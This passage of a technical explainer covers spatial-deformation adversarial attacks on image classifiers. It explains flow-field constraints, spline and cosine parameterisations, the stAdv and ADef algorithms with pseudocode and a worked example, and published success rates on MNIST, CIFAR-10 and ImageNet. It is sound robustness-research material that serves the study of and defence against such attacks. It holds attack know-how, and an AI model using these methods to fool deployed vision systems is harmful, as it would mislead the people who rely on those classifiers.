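A translation satisfies this constraint with $\gamma = 0$. If the cap $\delta$ applies to each coordinate, neighbours cannot differ by more than $2\delta$, so a $\gamma$ above that has no effect. Any $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the lookup points of a row in left-to-right order, so the picture cannot fold over itself along the row.

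Unlike the total variation penalty, the limit applies to every pair of neighboring pixels, so an attacker cannot offset a large jump in one place by keeping the rest of the field smooth. Small differences can still add up, and displacements $n$ pixels apart may differ by up to $n\gamma$. On an MNIST digit 28 pixels wide, $\gamma = 0.01$ lets the two ends of a row differ by 0.27 pixel. With $\gamma = 0.001$ the difference is at most 0.027 pixel, and the field is close to a shift of the whole picture. A very small $\gamma$ guarantees a coherent image but rules out many deformations that would look natural. Ruoss and colleagues use such limits because a proof of robustness needs an exact set of allowed fields.

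Sun and colleagues replaced stAdv's penalty with a cap on displacement alone. PGD can then clip displacements just as it clips pixel values, which makes the flow easy to combine with other attacks. This version doesn't require neighbouring pixels to move together, so only the size of the cap limits how much the picture's appearance changes.

### Fields built from a few numbers

A flow field that sets each pixel's displacement separately contains 100,352 numbers for a 224-by-224 image. An attacker can instead choose a few numbers and use them to compute every displacement with a formula that guarantees a smooth field.

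One such formula is the thin-plate spline, named after the way a thin metal sheet bends when someone pushes it at a few points. The attacker moves a set of control points, and the spline carries the rest of the image along. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, who warp radar images with nine control points, give the mapping for the horizontal coordinate as

$$u' = a_1 + a_u u + a_v v + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i^2 \ln r_i,$$

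where $r_i$ is the distance from the point $(u, v)$ to control point $i$. The vertical coordinate has a formula of the same form. A system of linear equations fixes the coefficients so that every control point lands where the attacker put it. With nine points, the attacker chooses 18 numbers.

A low-frequency cosine basis does without control points. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, build each component of the field from the $k \times k$ slowest waves of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. On an image of $N$ by $M$ pixels, up to scaling constants,

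$$\Delta u(n,m) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} c_{ij} \cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)i}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)j}{2M}.$$

The vertical component has its own coefficients, so the field has $2k^2$ parameters. With $k = 1$, the only wave is the constant one ($i = j = 0$), so the attacker can only translate the image. Increasing $k$ adds finer ripples. Moving one pixel across the image changes a wave by at most $\pi i/N$ of its amplitude, which is 1.4% for the $i = 1$ wave on an image 224 pixels wide.

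A flow with few parameters can still produce an unnatural picture. In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) used 68 facial landmarks as the control points of a thin-plate spline. When each landmark could move freely, repeated updates sometimes distorted the face severely, even with a penalty on the size of the displacements. They then sorted the landmarks into five groups, such as the nose and the mouth, and allowed the attack only to shift or scale each group as a whole. This preserved the structure of the face well enough for them to drop the penalty.

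The grouped attack used fewer parameters but fooled a face recognition network slightly more often, on 99.96% of faces, compared with 99.86% for free landmarks and 99.18% for stAdv. Shifting and scaling the nose alone succeeded on 89.37%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because only the free-landmark version penalized long displacements. Dabouei and colleagues judged naturalness from examples and did not test it with viewers.

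Denser sets of control points need a smoothness penalty of their own. Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFFS*, deform three-dimensional skull scans with a lattice of 32 control points along each axis. A cubic B-spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, computes each displacement from the four nearest control points in each direction. They warn that even so, unconstrained optimisation is likely to give unrealistic deformations. They therefore penalise the squared first derivatives of the field, which makes tears expensive, and also its bending energy. For a flat image with $n$ pixels, the bending energy is

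$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\left( \left\|\frac{\partial^2 \tau}{\partial x^2}\right\|^2 + 2\left\|\frac{\partial^2 \tau}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right\|^2 + \left\|\frac{\partial^2 \tau}{\partial y^2}\right\|^2 \right).$$

Second derivatives measure how quickly the stretching changes from place to place, so a uniform stretch across the whole image has no bending energy, while total variation and $\gamma$ both penalize it.

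Zhang and colleagues found that letting the control points move farther generally raised both the attack success rate and LPIPS, an image distance computed from a neural network's internal activations to match human judgement. *WaNet* (2021), which uses a fixed warp as a hidden trigger planted in a network during training, reports almost invisible warping with fewer than six control points along each side and a strength below 0.75. Smooth splines also bend straight lines, and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites this distortion to explain why splines helped its additive attack less than changes of perspective, which keep lines straight.

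### Translations and rotations

A translation has two parameters, and all its displacements are equal. A rotation has only its angle $\theta$. With $u$ and $v$ measured from the centre of the image, Alfarra and colleagues give its displacements as

$$\Delta u = u(\cos\theta - 1) - v\sin\theta, \qquad \Delta v = u\sin\theta + v(\cos\theta - 1).$$

Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ moves a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. This displacement grows with $r$, so even a slight rotation of a large image can exceed a cap on displacement near the edges. On an image 299 pixels wide, a rotation of one degree moves the corners by 3.7 pixels, more than ADef's limit of 3.

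In a rotation, the difference in displacement between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. One step to the right or down changes one component of the displacement by $\sin\theta$ and the other by the smaller amount $1 - \cos\theta$. A rotation therefore exceeds a limit on $\gamma$ either at every pixel or at none. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the largest rotation allowed is about 5.7 degrees. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the large $\gamma$ of rotations to a singularity at the centre, but the formula has no singularity there.

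The next table lists the measures for five fields on a 28-by-28 image. All five have a maximum displacement of one pixel, so a cap on displacement alone would not distinguish between them.

| Field | Total variation | Largest neighbour difference | Bending energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by 1 pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal stretch, 1 pixel at each side | 112 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rotation by 3 degrees | 158 | 0.05 | 0 |
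| Tear: left half up 1 pixel, right half down 1 | 112 | 2 | about 0.3 |
| Jitter: each pixel 1 left or 1 right at random | about 3,000 | 2 | over 10 |

Total variation clearly distinguishes the jitter, but it gives the tear the same score as the stretch and a lower score than the rotation. The largest neighbour difference separates the tear from the three smooth fields. Bending energy does too, and it lets the attacker rotate or stretch the whole image without penalty.

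Even a perfectly smooth field can fool a classifier if it is allowed to move pixels far. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to about a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They tried a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and translation on each image. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from that time on the worst combination for each image.

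| Dataset | No attack | Translation only | Rotation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

These images look natural, but they have clearly been altered. Rotating an MNIST image by 30 degrees moves its corners by almost 10 pixels, and anyone comparing it with the original would notice.

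With so few parameters, random search also works better for the attacker than following the gradient. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while taking the worst of ten random combinations of angle and shift lowered it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Sun and colleagues later optimised a per-pixel flow together with a general affine transformation, which covers rotation, translation, scaling and shear. In their plots for CIFAR-10, the loss surface of the combined attack was much more regular, so gradient steps should work better there than on rotations and translations alone.

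## The stAdv attack: finding the flow by minimising a loss

Xiao and colleagues write the quantity that stAdv minimises as a sum of two terms:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the whole flow field, $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the warped image is from getting the target label, and $L_{\text{flow}}$ is the total variation penalty. The weight $\tau$ balances the smoothness of the flow against progress towards the target label. The only unknowns are the displacements, which come to 1,568 numbers for an MNIST digit and 178,802 for a 299 by 299 pixel photograph.

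### The margin loss

For $L_{\text{adv}}$, Xiao and colleagues borrowed the loss from Carlini and Wagner's additive attack and applied it to the warped image $x'$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class $t$. Dumont (2018), who wrote the stadv package, checks the formula on the logits −20.3, 4.7, 5.8 and 7.2. If the third class is the target, the difference is 7.2 − 5.8 = 1.4. The loss falls as the flow raises the third logit or lowers the fourth. With $\kappa = 10$, it keeps falling until the target logit is 10 above the highest other logit.

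Xiao and colleagues print the last term as $\kappa$ instead of $-\kappa$, including in their conference version. With $\kappa = 10$, the printed formula would give a loss of 10 for these four logits. A small change in the flow would not change the loss, so the gradient would be zero and the search could not start. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, and it doesn't affect their results because they set $\kappa = 0$. Dumont's code has the minus sign.

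For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead minimises $\max(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\, -\kappa)$, where the first argument is the logit of the correct label $y$ minus the largest other logit.

### How τ prices roughness

The zero flow has no penalty, so its total loss equals the initial margin. The best flow's weighted penalty can't exceed that margin, because leaving the image unchanged would then give a lower loss. If the initial margin is 10 and $\tau$ is 0.05, the penalty before weighting can be at most 200. The table covers three flow fields on a 28-by-28 image, each with a maximum displacement of one pixel, at two values of $\tau$.

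| Field | Penalty | Cost at τ = 0.05 | Cost at τ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stretch | 112 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| Rotation by 3 degrees | 158 | 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Random jitter | about 3,000 | about 150 | about 1.5 |

With a flow-loss weight of 0.05, jitter of this size adds fifteen times as much to the total loss as closing a margin of 10 would remove, but with a weight of 0.0005 it adds less than closing the margin would remove.

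Xiao and colleagues used $\tau = 0.05$ in their main experiments. For the examples in their appendix, including the ImageNet-style photographs, they searched values from 0.0005 to 0.05 for the one that fooled the network with the least deformation. Their published success rates come from the main experiments, but their published flow sizes come from the searched runs, so the flows that produced those success rates may have different sizes.

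A fixed $\tau$ is stricter on larger images because the penalty is a sum over pixels, while the margin is a single number. The one-pixel stretch has a penalty of 112 on an MNIST digit but 1,196 on a 299-by-299 photograph. This may be why the search included such low values of $\tau$.

Once the target label has the highest score, the margin loss stays at zero and only the penalty still has a gradient. Further steps smooth the flow and tend to shrink the target's lead until it is almost gone. Rounding the pixel values to 8 bits can then return the image to its original label. An attacker can keep a larger lead by setting $\kappa$ above zero.

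### The search, step by step

Xiao and colleagues minimise the loss with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that Liu and Nocedal described in 1989. Unlike plain gradient descent, which uses only the gradient at the current point, L-BFGS also compares gradients from recent steps to estimate how the gradient changes, and uses that estimate to set the direction and length of the next step. A full table of these changes for a 299-by-299 photograph would have about 32 billion entries, so L-BFGS keeps only a short history, which in Dumont's code is the last 20 steps.

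The attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a target class, a value of $\tau$ and a starting flow.
2. Warp the original image with the current flow.
3. Run the classifier on the warped image and add the margin loss to $\tau$ times the penalty.
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient of this total with respect to every displacement.
5. Combine the gradient with the stored history to get a search direction.
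6. Try a full step in that direction. If the loss doesn't fall enough, shorten the step and try again. This is the backtracking line search.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling, then warp the original with the final flow and check the label.

L-BFGS works best on smooth functions, and this loss has kinks where two classes tie, where neighbouring displacements are equal and where a lookup point crosses a pixel. Dumont's demonstration, which turns an MNIST 0 into a 2, ran for 8 iterations and evaluated the loss 73 times, about nine per iteration. Kinks would explain why the line search rejected so many steps, though one run isn't enough to establish that.

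### Replacing the penalty with a cap

Many later attacks use Adam instead of L-BFGS. Adam divides each displacement's step by the recent size of its gradient, so displacements with weak gradients change almost as fast as those with strong ones. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) uses Adam and adds a third term to the stAdv loss. This term pushes the heat map that explains the classifier's decision to look the way the attacker wants. *SSTA* uses AdamW, a variant of Adam.

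On 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images, Jordan and colleagues also limited each lookup point to within 1.6 pixels of its output pixel horizontally and vertically, which allows up to 2.26 pixels diagonally. They kept the margin loss with $\kappa = 0$ and the penalty with $\tau = 0.05$. They ran Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 for at least 100 steps, continuing until the loss converged. After each step they clipped the horizontal and vertical components of the flow to the 1.6-pixel limit, as PGD does with pixel values.

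*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) gives a version closer to ordinary PGD. It starts from a random flow within the budget and repeats

$$f \leftarrow P\Big(f + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_f L(\theta, x', y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ is the classifier's training loss and $P$ returns the flow to the allowed set. Each step updates the flow and warps the original image afresh, which keeps blur from accumulating.

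With only a penalty on the flow, the attacker looks for a small flow that is just sufficient to change the label, but the flow can grow as large as needed to do so. A success rate near 100% therefore means little without knowing how far the pixels moved. If the flow is capped, the attacker looks for the worst flow within the cap, and the network may still classify some images correctly. The share of images it classifies correctly is its robust accuracy, which can be used to compare networks. A cap also defines the fixed set of allowed changes that adversarial training needs.

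Jordan and colleagues' version lies between the two. Its margin loss is flat once the attack succeeds, so the optimiser stops at a flow that works instead of finding the worst flow in the budget, and the penalty then smooths that flow. Raising $\kappa$, or using the training loss as *Joint Adversarial Training* does, makes the optimiser continue towards a more confident misclassification.

The capped version keeps the penalty because smoothness is harder to enforce by projection. Clipping one displacement to a maximum length doesn't affect the others, but reducing the difference between two neighbouring displacements also changes how much each differs from its other neighbours. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) faced the same difficulty in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, with an attack that changes an image's colours through one smooth function. They also clipped the size of the changes and used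 a penalty to encourage smoothness.

### Results on undefended networks

Xiao and colleagues attacked three small MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks with full knowledge of their weights.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST | Model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST | Model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 (0.47 million weights) | 93.16% | 99.56% |
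| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 (46.16 million weights) | 95.82% | 98.84% |

The wide network has almost a hundred times as many weights as the other CIFAR-10 network and was barely harder to fool. Xiao and colleagues don't state which test images they attacked, or whether they counted any wrong label as a success or only the chosen one. They probably counted only the chosen label, since they define the loss for a targeted attack and show examples of digits altered to be classified as each of the other nine.

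For ImageNet, "Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples" gives examples but no success rate, so it doesn't show how often the attack fails there or how much deformation a typical photograph needs. The examples are warped photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Inception-v3 labelled a jeep as a house finch, a strawberry as a tench and a vase as a marmoset.

The capped version is about as effective on CIFAR-10. Jordan and colleagues reduced an undefended ResNet-32's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.75%, and Laidlaw and Feizi reduced another's from 92.2% to 0.9%. These attacks were untargeted, and they made the networks misclassify about 98% and 99% of the images they had previously classified correctly. Additive PGD at 8/255 reduced both networks' accuracy to 0%, but this doesn't show that moving pixels is the weaker method, because there is no basis for treating 8/255 and a cap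 on displacement as equivalent budgets.

### Where the flows concentrate

Xiao and colleagues drew the optimised flows as arrows over a few images. On an MNIST 0 that the network classified as a 2, most of the movement is along the edge of the stroke. Neighbouring arrows mostly agree, though the direction sometimes changes along the edge. On a CIFAR-10 aeroplane classified as a bird, the flow is mainly on the plane and is usually larger near its outline. For an image of a mountain bike, they tried goldfish, Maltese dog and tabby cat as target classes. The arrows point in different directions for each target but cover much the same area.

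Xiao and colleagues interpret the flow's concentration at edges as a sign that object boundaries matter to the classifier. This is plausible, but the warp alone would produce much of the pattern, since displacements in flat areas have no effect. A bicycle also has many thin, high-contrast parts. To separate the two causes, they could have divided the flow at each pixel by the local contrast or compared it with the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel values, but they did neither.

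They also computed class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a class's score. On the original photograph of the bike, Inception-v3's map highlights the bicycle. On the three warped copies, which look almost the same to a person, the maps highlight other regions, which differ between the copies labelled goldfish, dog and cat. In a photograph labelled "cinema", the original map covers a tower and a building. When FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack or stAdv changes the label to "missile", the map covers only the tower.

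The maps are consistent with the idea that the attack makes the network rely on different evidence, but they only weakly support it. Each map is for one class, so the maps for "goldfish" and "mountain bike" would normally differ even on the same unaltered photograph. A better test would compare the goldfish map before and after the warp, but Xiao and colleagues show only one map per image. The flow pictures and activation maps illustrate the attack, but neither comes with a measurement over a whole test set, so they don't establish how it usually works.

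### Reproducing the attack

Den Haan, He and colleagues rebuilt stAdv from the paper's description in a student project, *Reproduction of Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Their MNIST networks matched the accuracy of the original ones, but the attack made model A misclassify only 17.85% of images, and models B and C even fewer. They cite another independent attempt that reached 38.0%. They had to guess the starting flow, the L-BFGS settings and the choice of test images, and they concluded that they could not reproduce the paper.

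Jordan and colleagues fooled undefended networks nearly every time with optimised flows, as did Laidlaw and Feizi, so the trouble probably comes from details of the search. Public implementations differ in several of these details.

Den Haan and colleagues tried starting the flow from zeros, random values and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In stadv, the user chooses the starting flow. Its demonstration draws each displacement at random between 0 and 1 pixel, which already moves and blurs the digit. The weighted penalty for such a start averages about 84. The demonstration's final loss was 3.04, so most of the decrease in loss came from smoothing the starting noise.

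When two neighbouring displacements are equal, the square root in the penalty has an infinite slope. The chain rule multiplies this slope by zero, so the computed gradient is "not a number". When the optimisation starts from the zero flow, this happens for every neighbouring pair at the first step. Dumont adds 0.00000001 under the root, which keeps the gradient finite and barely changes the penalty.

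Dumont's code compares each pixel with its four diagonal neighbours instead of the four beside, above and below it, so one very rough flow gets a low penalty. In this flow, the pixels are arranged like a chessboard, with black squares moving one pixel left and white squares one pixel right. Diagonal neighbours are the same colour and move the same way, so the differences between them are zero except at the border. On a 28-by-28 image, the penalty is 432, compared with 6,048 using the neighbours beside, above and below.

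By default, stadv pads the flow by repeating its values at the edge of the image, so a uniform shift has no penalty. The demonstration pads the flow with zeros instead, so shifting the whole digit by one pixel has a penalty of 220, or 11 after multiplying by $\tau = 0.05$.

Storing a flow in coordinates from −1 to 1 instead of pixels shrinks its penalty by a factor of 16 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 150 on a 299-by-299 photograph. Using the same $\tau = 0.05$ in both systems therefore gives very different attacks.

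**Step size and number of steps.** Adam moves a displacement by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the units matter here too. At Jordan and colleagues' rate of 0.01, reaching the cap takes about 10 steps if the program stores coordinates and 160 if it stores pixels. Laidlaw and Feizi used the same toolbox with a rate of 0.001, taking 100 steps in training and 300 in evaluation. In 300 steps, a lookup point can move about 4.8 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image if the rate applies to coordinates, but only 0.3 pixel if it applies to pixels. They also kept the flow from the step with the lowest loss, which is sensible because Adam, unlike a line search, can increase the loss from one step to the next.

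By default, the attack library advertorch allows up to 1,000 iterations, stops early if the search gets stuck, and sets a trade-off constant $c$ to 1 without trying other values. If $c$ multiplies the classification loss, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's attack, this corresponds to $\tau = 1$, twenty times the value Xiao and colleagues used. A network may therefore withstand the default attack only because the penalty on rough flows is too high.

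## The ADef attack: finding the flow by repeated linear steps

ADef finds a flow field by repeating a short calculation a few times. For small displacements, the classifier's scores change roughly in proportion to the flow. The attacker treats this approximation as exact, computes the smallest flow field that would make a wrong label's score equal to the correct label's, and warps the image with it. If the classifier still gives the correct label, the attacker repeats the calculation on the warped image.

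The method first appeared in Gauksson's master's thesis, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017), about a month before stAdv. Alaifari and colleagues came across stAdv while writing their paper on ADef, so the two groups seem to have developed the idea independently.

### The additive method behind it

The step comes from an additive attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. As before, $f(x)$ is a wrong label's logit minus the correct label's. If $f$ were linear, the images with $f = 0$ would form a flat surface, and the shortest way to reach it would be straight across:

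$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

This surface is curved in a real network, so the attacker takes the step, recomputes the gradient and repeats. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function reaches zero, applied to one equation with many unknowns. The attacker never revises earlier steps, so the total change is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that it was very small in practice.

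### One equation with thousands of unknowns

Alaifari and colleagues apply the same idea to displacements. In this section, $\tau$ is the flow field, not the weight in stAdv's loss. If $x^\tau$ is the image warped by $\tau$, the margin becomes a function of the flow, $g(\tau) = f(x^\tau)$. It starts at $g(0) = f(x) < 0$, and the attacker wants to raise it to zero or above. Near the zero flow,

$$g(\tau) \approx f(x) + G \cdot \tau, \qquad G_p = \sum_c \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,c}}\,\nabla x_{p,c},$$

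where $p$ is a pixel and $c$ a colour channel. The vector $G_p$ multiplies the classifier's gradient by the image gradient, as in the first-order form of the warp. Its two entries give the rate at which the margin rises as pixel $p$'s lookup point moves right or down. The attacker needs only the ordinary gradient with respect to pixel values and does not have to backpropagate through the warp.

Someone without access to the weights can estimate that gradient by changing the input slightly and recording the classifier's output. Gauksson did this in the thesis to imitate a black-box attack. Changing one pixel at a time would take 784 extra queries per step on an MNIST digit, but the thesis reports that a simple dimensionality reduction lowers that number significantly.

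Setting the approximation to zero gives

$$G \cdot \tau = -f(x).$$

This is a single equation with two unknowns per pixel. The attacker could satisfy it by moving only one influential pixel a long way, or by moving thousands of pixels slightly.

ADef uses the least-squares solution, which has the smallest sum of squared displacements. To find it, write any solution as $tG + v$, where $v$ is perpendicular to $G$. The equation fixes $t$ at $-f(x)/\|G\|^2$ and doesn't involve $v$ at all. The squared length is $t^2\|G\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, so the shortest solution has $v = 0$:

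$$\tau = -\frac{f(x)}{\|G\|^2}\,G.$$

ADef moves each pixel in proportion to its influence on the margin. Alaifari and colleagues measure a field's size by its maximum displacement, but the resulting field doesn't minimise that measure. To minimise it, the attacker would move every pixel with any influence by the same distance, including pixels in areas that are almost flat.

### Smoothing the solution

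The shortest field can be ragged, because $G$ may point in different directions at neighbouring pixels. ADef therefore uses the filtered and rescaled step

$$\tau = -\frac{f(x)}{\|SG\|^2}\,S(SG),$$

which still solves the equation because the Gaussian filter $S$ is symmetric. The attacker arrives at the same step by considering only filtered fields, $\tau = S\rho$, and looking for the shortest raw field $\rho$. The equation becomes $(SG) \cdot \rho = -f(x)$, which is the earlier problem with $SG$ in place of $G$, so $\rho$ is a multiple of $SG$. The filter appears twice, once on the gradient and once on the resulting field. Two passes of a Gaussian filter equal one pass of a filter $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, so a setting of $\sigma = 1$ smooths the gradient field like a filter of width 1.41 pixels.

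### The loop

In pseudocode, with the overshoot and the running total of the fields included, the attack is:

```
y ← x                          (current image)
total ← 0                      (sum of the fields so far)

while y has the correct label and is not on a boundary:
    for each candidate wrong label k:
        f   ← logit of k minus logit of the correct label, at y
        G   ← gradient of f × image gradient of y, summed over colours
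        A   ← S(G)
        τ_k ← −f / ‖A‖² × S(A)
    τ ← the τ_k with the smallest maximum displacement
    y ← y warped by τ
    total ← total + τ

if y is on a boundary:
    y ← x warped by (1 + η) × total
return y
```

The wrong label with the closest score isn't always the easiest to reach. Without smoothing, a step's overall length is the gap in logits divided by the length of $G$. A label that trails by 2 with a $G$ of length 1 needs a field of length 2, while one that trails by 3 with a $G$ of length 3 needs a field of length 1. On MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues compared all nine wrong labels. On ImageNet they tried only the label with the second highest probability, which avoids computing gradients for hundreds of others.

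The overshoot $\eta$ is for cases where the steps converge to an exact tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the total change by 2%, while ADef uses 20% on MNIST and 10% on ImageNet.

The open-source attack library Foolbox includes a version of ADef. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, it runs for at most 100 steps and considers up to ten of the most likely classes. The function signature sets the filter width to 1.0, but the description below it lists the default as no smoothing, so anyone comparing results should set the width explicitly.

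### One step by hand

Take an image that is a single row of four pixels, with values 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and an invented linear classifier whose margin is

$$f(x) = x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.26.$$

For this image, $f = 0.2 + 1.6 - 2.26 = -0.46$, so the label is correct. The attacker has to brighten pixels 2 and 3. The image gradient in the table is half the difference between a pixel's two neighbours. At the ends, it is the difference between the pixel and its only neighbour. The filter gives a pixel half the weight and each neighbour a quarter, and it repeats the end values at the border.

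| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Image gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $G$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shortest field, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0 |
| $SG$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Smoothed field | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| New value | 0.035 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1 |

The squared length of $SG$ is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.46. The factor $-f/\|SG\|^2$ is therefore 1, and the smoothed field is $SG$ filtered once more. Its predicted rise is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, just enough for a tie. The unsmoothed field gives the same predicted rise with an overall length of 0.51 instead of 0.62, but its longest displacement is larger because the filter spreads the movement over more pixels. On photographs, filtering increased the longest displacement instead.

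The actual margin after the warp is 0.41 + 1.76 − 2.26 = −0.09, so the label is still correct. Pixel 2 gained more than the approximation predicted, but pixel 3 gained only half of what was predicted because the image is flatter on its right than on its left.

A second step from the new image raises the margin to −0.028. Warping the original image once by the sum of the two fields gives a margin of −0.002. Lengthening the summed field by 20% raises the margin to 0.089, and the classifier misclassifies the image.

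### Adding up the steps

The example shows that two warps in succession don't give quite the same image as one warp with the summed field. After two steps, the lookup for pixel $p$ first moves by $\tau_2(p)$, into the image that the first step produced. There it picks up the first field's displacement at the new location, so the total is

$$\tau_2(p) + \tau_1\big(p + \tau_2(p)\big).$$

The sum uses $\tau_1(p)$ instead, so the error is the amount by which $\tau_1$ changes over the displacement $\tau_2$. If $\tau_2$ is 0.2 pixel long and $\tau_1$ changes by 0.05 pixel from one pixel to the next, the error is about 0.01 pixel. If neighbouring displacements in an unfiltered field differ by a whole pixel, the error can be 0.2 pixel, which changes pixel values at a black-white edge by a fifth of the full range.

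The approximation therefore fails when the fields are rough or the steps long, and the errors can accumulate over many steps.

In the four-pixel example, nearly all of the gap between −0.028 and −0.002 comes instead from the blur added by the second warp. Warping once with the summed field avoids this blur, but the attacker must then check the label again, because the classifier has not yet been run on the resulting image.

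### Results on undefended networks

Alaifari and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks on the MNIST test set and two standard ImageNet networks on the validation set. They counted only images the network had classified correctly, accepted any wrong label as a success, and applied their 3-pixel limit to the summed field.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Mean maximum displacement (pixels) | Mean steps |
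|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 | 4.2 |

Against MNIST-A, ADef failed on about 15 of some 9,900 digits, and against Inception-v3 on about 410 of some 38,800 photographs. These results included the first published success rates for deformation attacks on ImageNet.

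The displacements are averages over successful attacks only, so they leave out the images that were hardest to fool.

A displacement of 1.2 pixels is about 4% of the width of an MNIST image, while 0.6 pixels is 0.2% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are much more vulnerable to deformation than MNIST classifiers. The numbers support this for untargeted attacks, but the tasks differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the second most likely label may be a close relative of the correct one. *Adversarial deformations for DNNs* (Alberti, 2019) shows a deformed image of a ptarmigan that a classifier labels a partridge, which is a much milder mistake than reading a 4 as a 9.

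The 3-pixel limit is also much looser for a digit, because it is more than a tenth of the image's width. Most successful fields were well below the limit, but some deformed digits still took on features of the wrong class. In one, the top of a 4 curved slightly towards the shape of a 9. Classifying such a digit as a 9 is a less clear error than mislabelling a photograph after a shift of half a pixel.

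### Targeted attacks

For a targeted attack, the attacker keeps $k$ fixed at the chosen label and repeats the steps until the classifier gives that label. The required deformation then depends heavily on the choice. Alaifari and colleagues deformed one handwritten 9 into each of the other digits, as MNIST-A saw them:

| Target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
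| Maximum displacement (pixels) | 2.37 | 2.53 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 2.22 |

The 4, which resembles a 9, required less than a quarter as much displacement as the 1. An untargeted attack would normally end at the 4.

The results for photographs are similar. In Alberti's slides, an untargeted attack changes a fig's label to "grocery store" with a maximum displacement of 0.90 pixel, and a targeted one changes it to "gazelle" with 2.60. Alaifari and colleagues also made ResNet-101 give a photograph the label it had originally ranked last of 1,000. They report no success rate for targeted attacks, and the targeted attack on the fig used nearly all of the 3-pixel allowance, so the success rates above 98% don't necessarily apply to arbitrary targets.

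### ADef compared with stAdv

| | stAdv | ADef |
|---|---|---|
| What it minimises | margin loss plus weighted total variation penalty | sum of squared displacements at each step (of the raw field, if smoothed), subject to one linear equation |
| Derivatives | gradients, plus an estimate of curvature from recent steps | gradients only |
| When it stops | when the loss stops falling | when the label is wrong |
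| Smoothness | penalty on differences between neighbours | Gaussian filter of fixed width |
| Limit on displacement | none | none during the search; 3-pixel test afterwards |
| Main settings | penalty weight, starting flow, optimiser | filter width, overshoot, candidate labels |

Alaifari and colleagues describe stAdv's solver as second-order and their own method as first-order. The distinction is a little loose, since stAdv's solver, L-BFGS, only estimates curvature. In practice, it matters more that ADef calculates the length of each step from the margin, so it needs no learning rate or line search. An attacker rebuilding ADef has fewer details to guess than den Haan and colleagues had when they rebuilt stAdv.

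The amount of computation ADef needs depends on the number of candidate labels. On ImageNet, with one candidate, four steps take about four gradient computations. On MNIST-A, comparing nine wrong labels takes the gradients of ten logits at each step, or about 70 over seven steps. Dumont's demonstration of stAdv on a single digit evaluated its loss 73 times, so the two attacks may need about the same amount of computation on MNIST.

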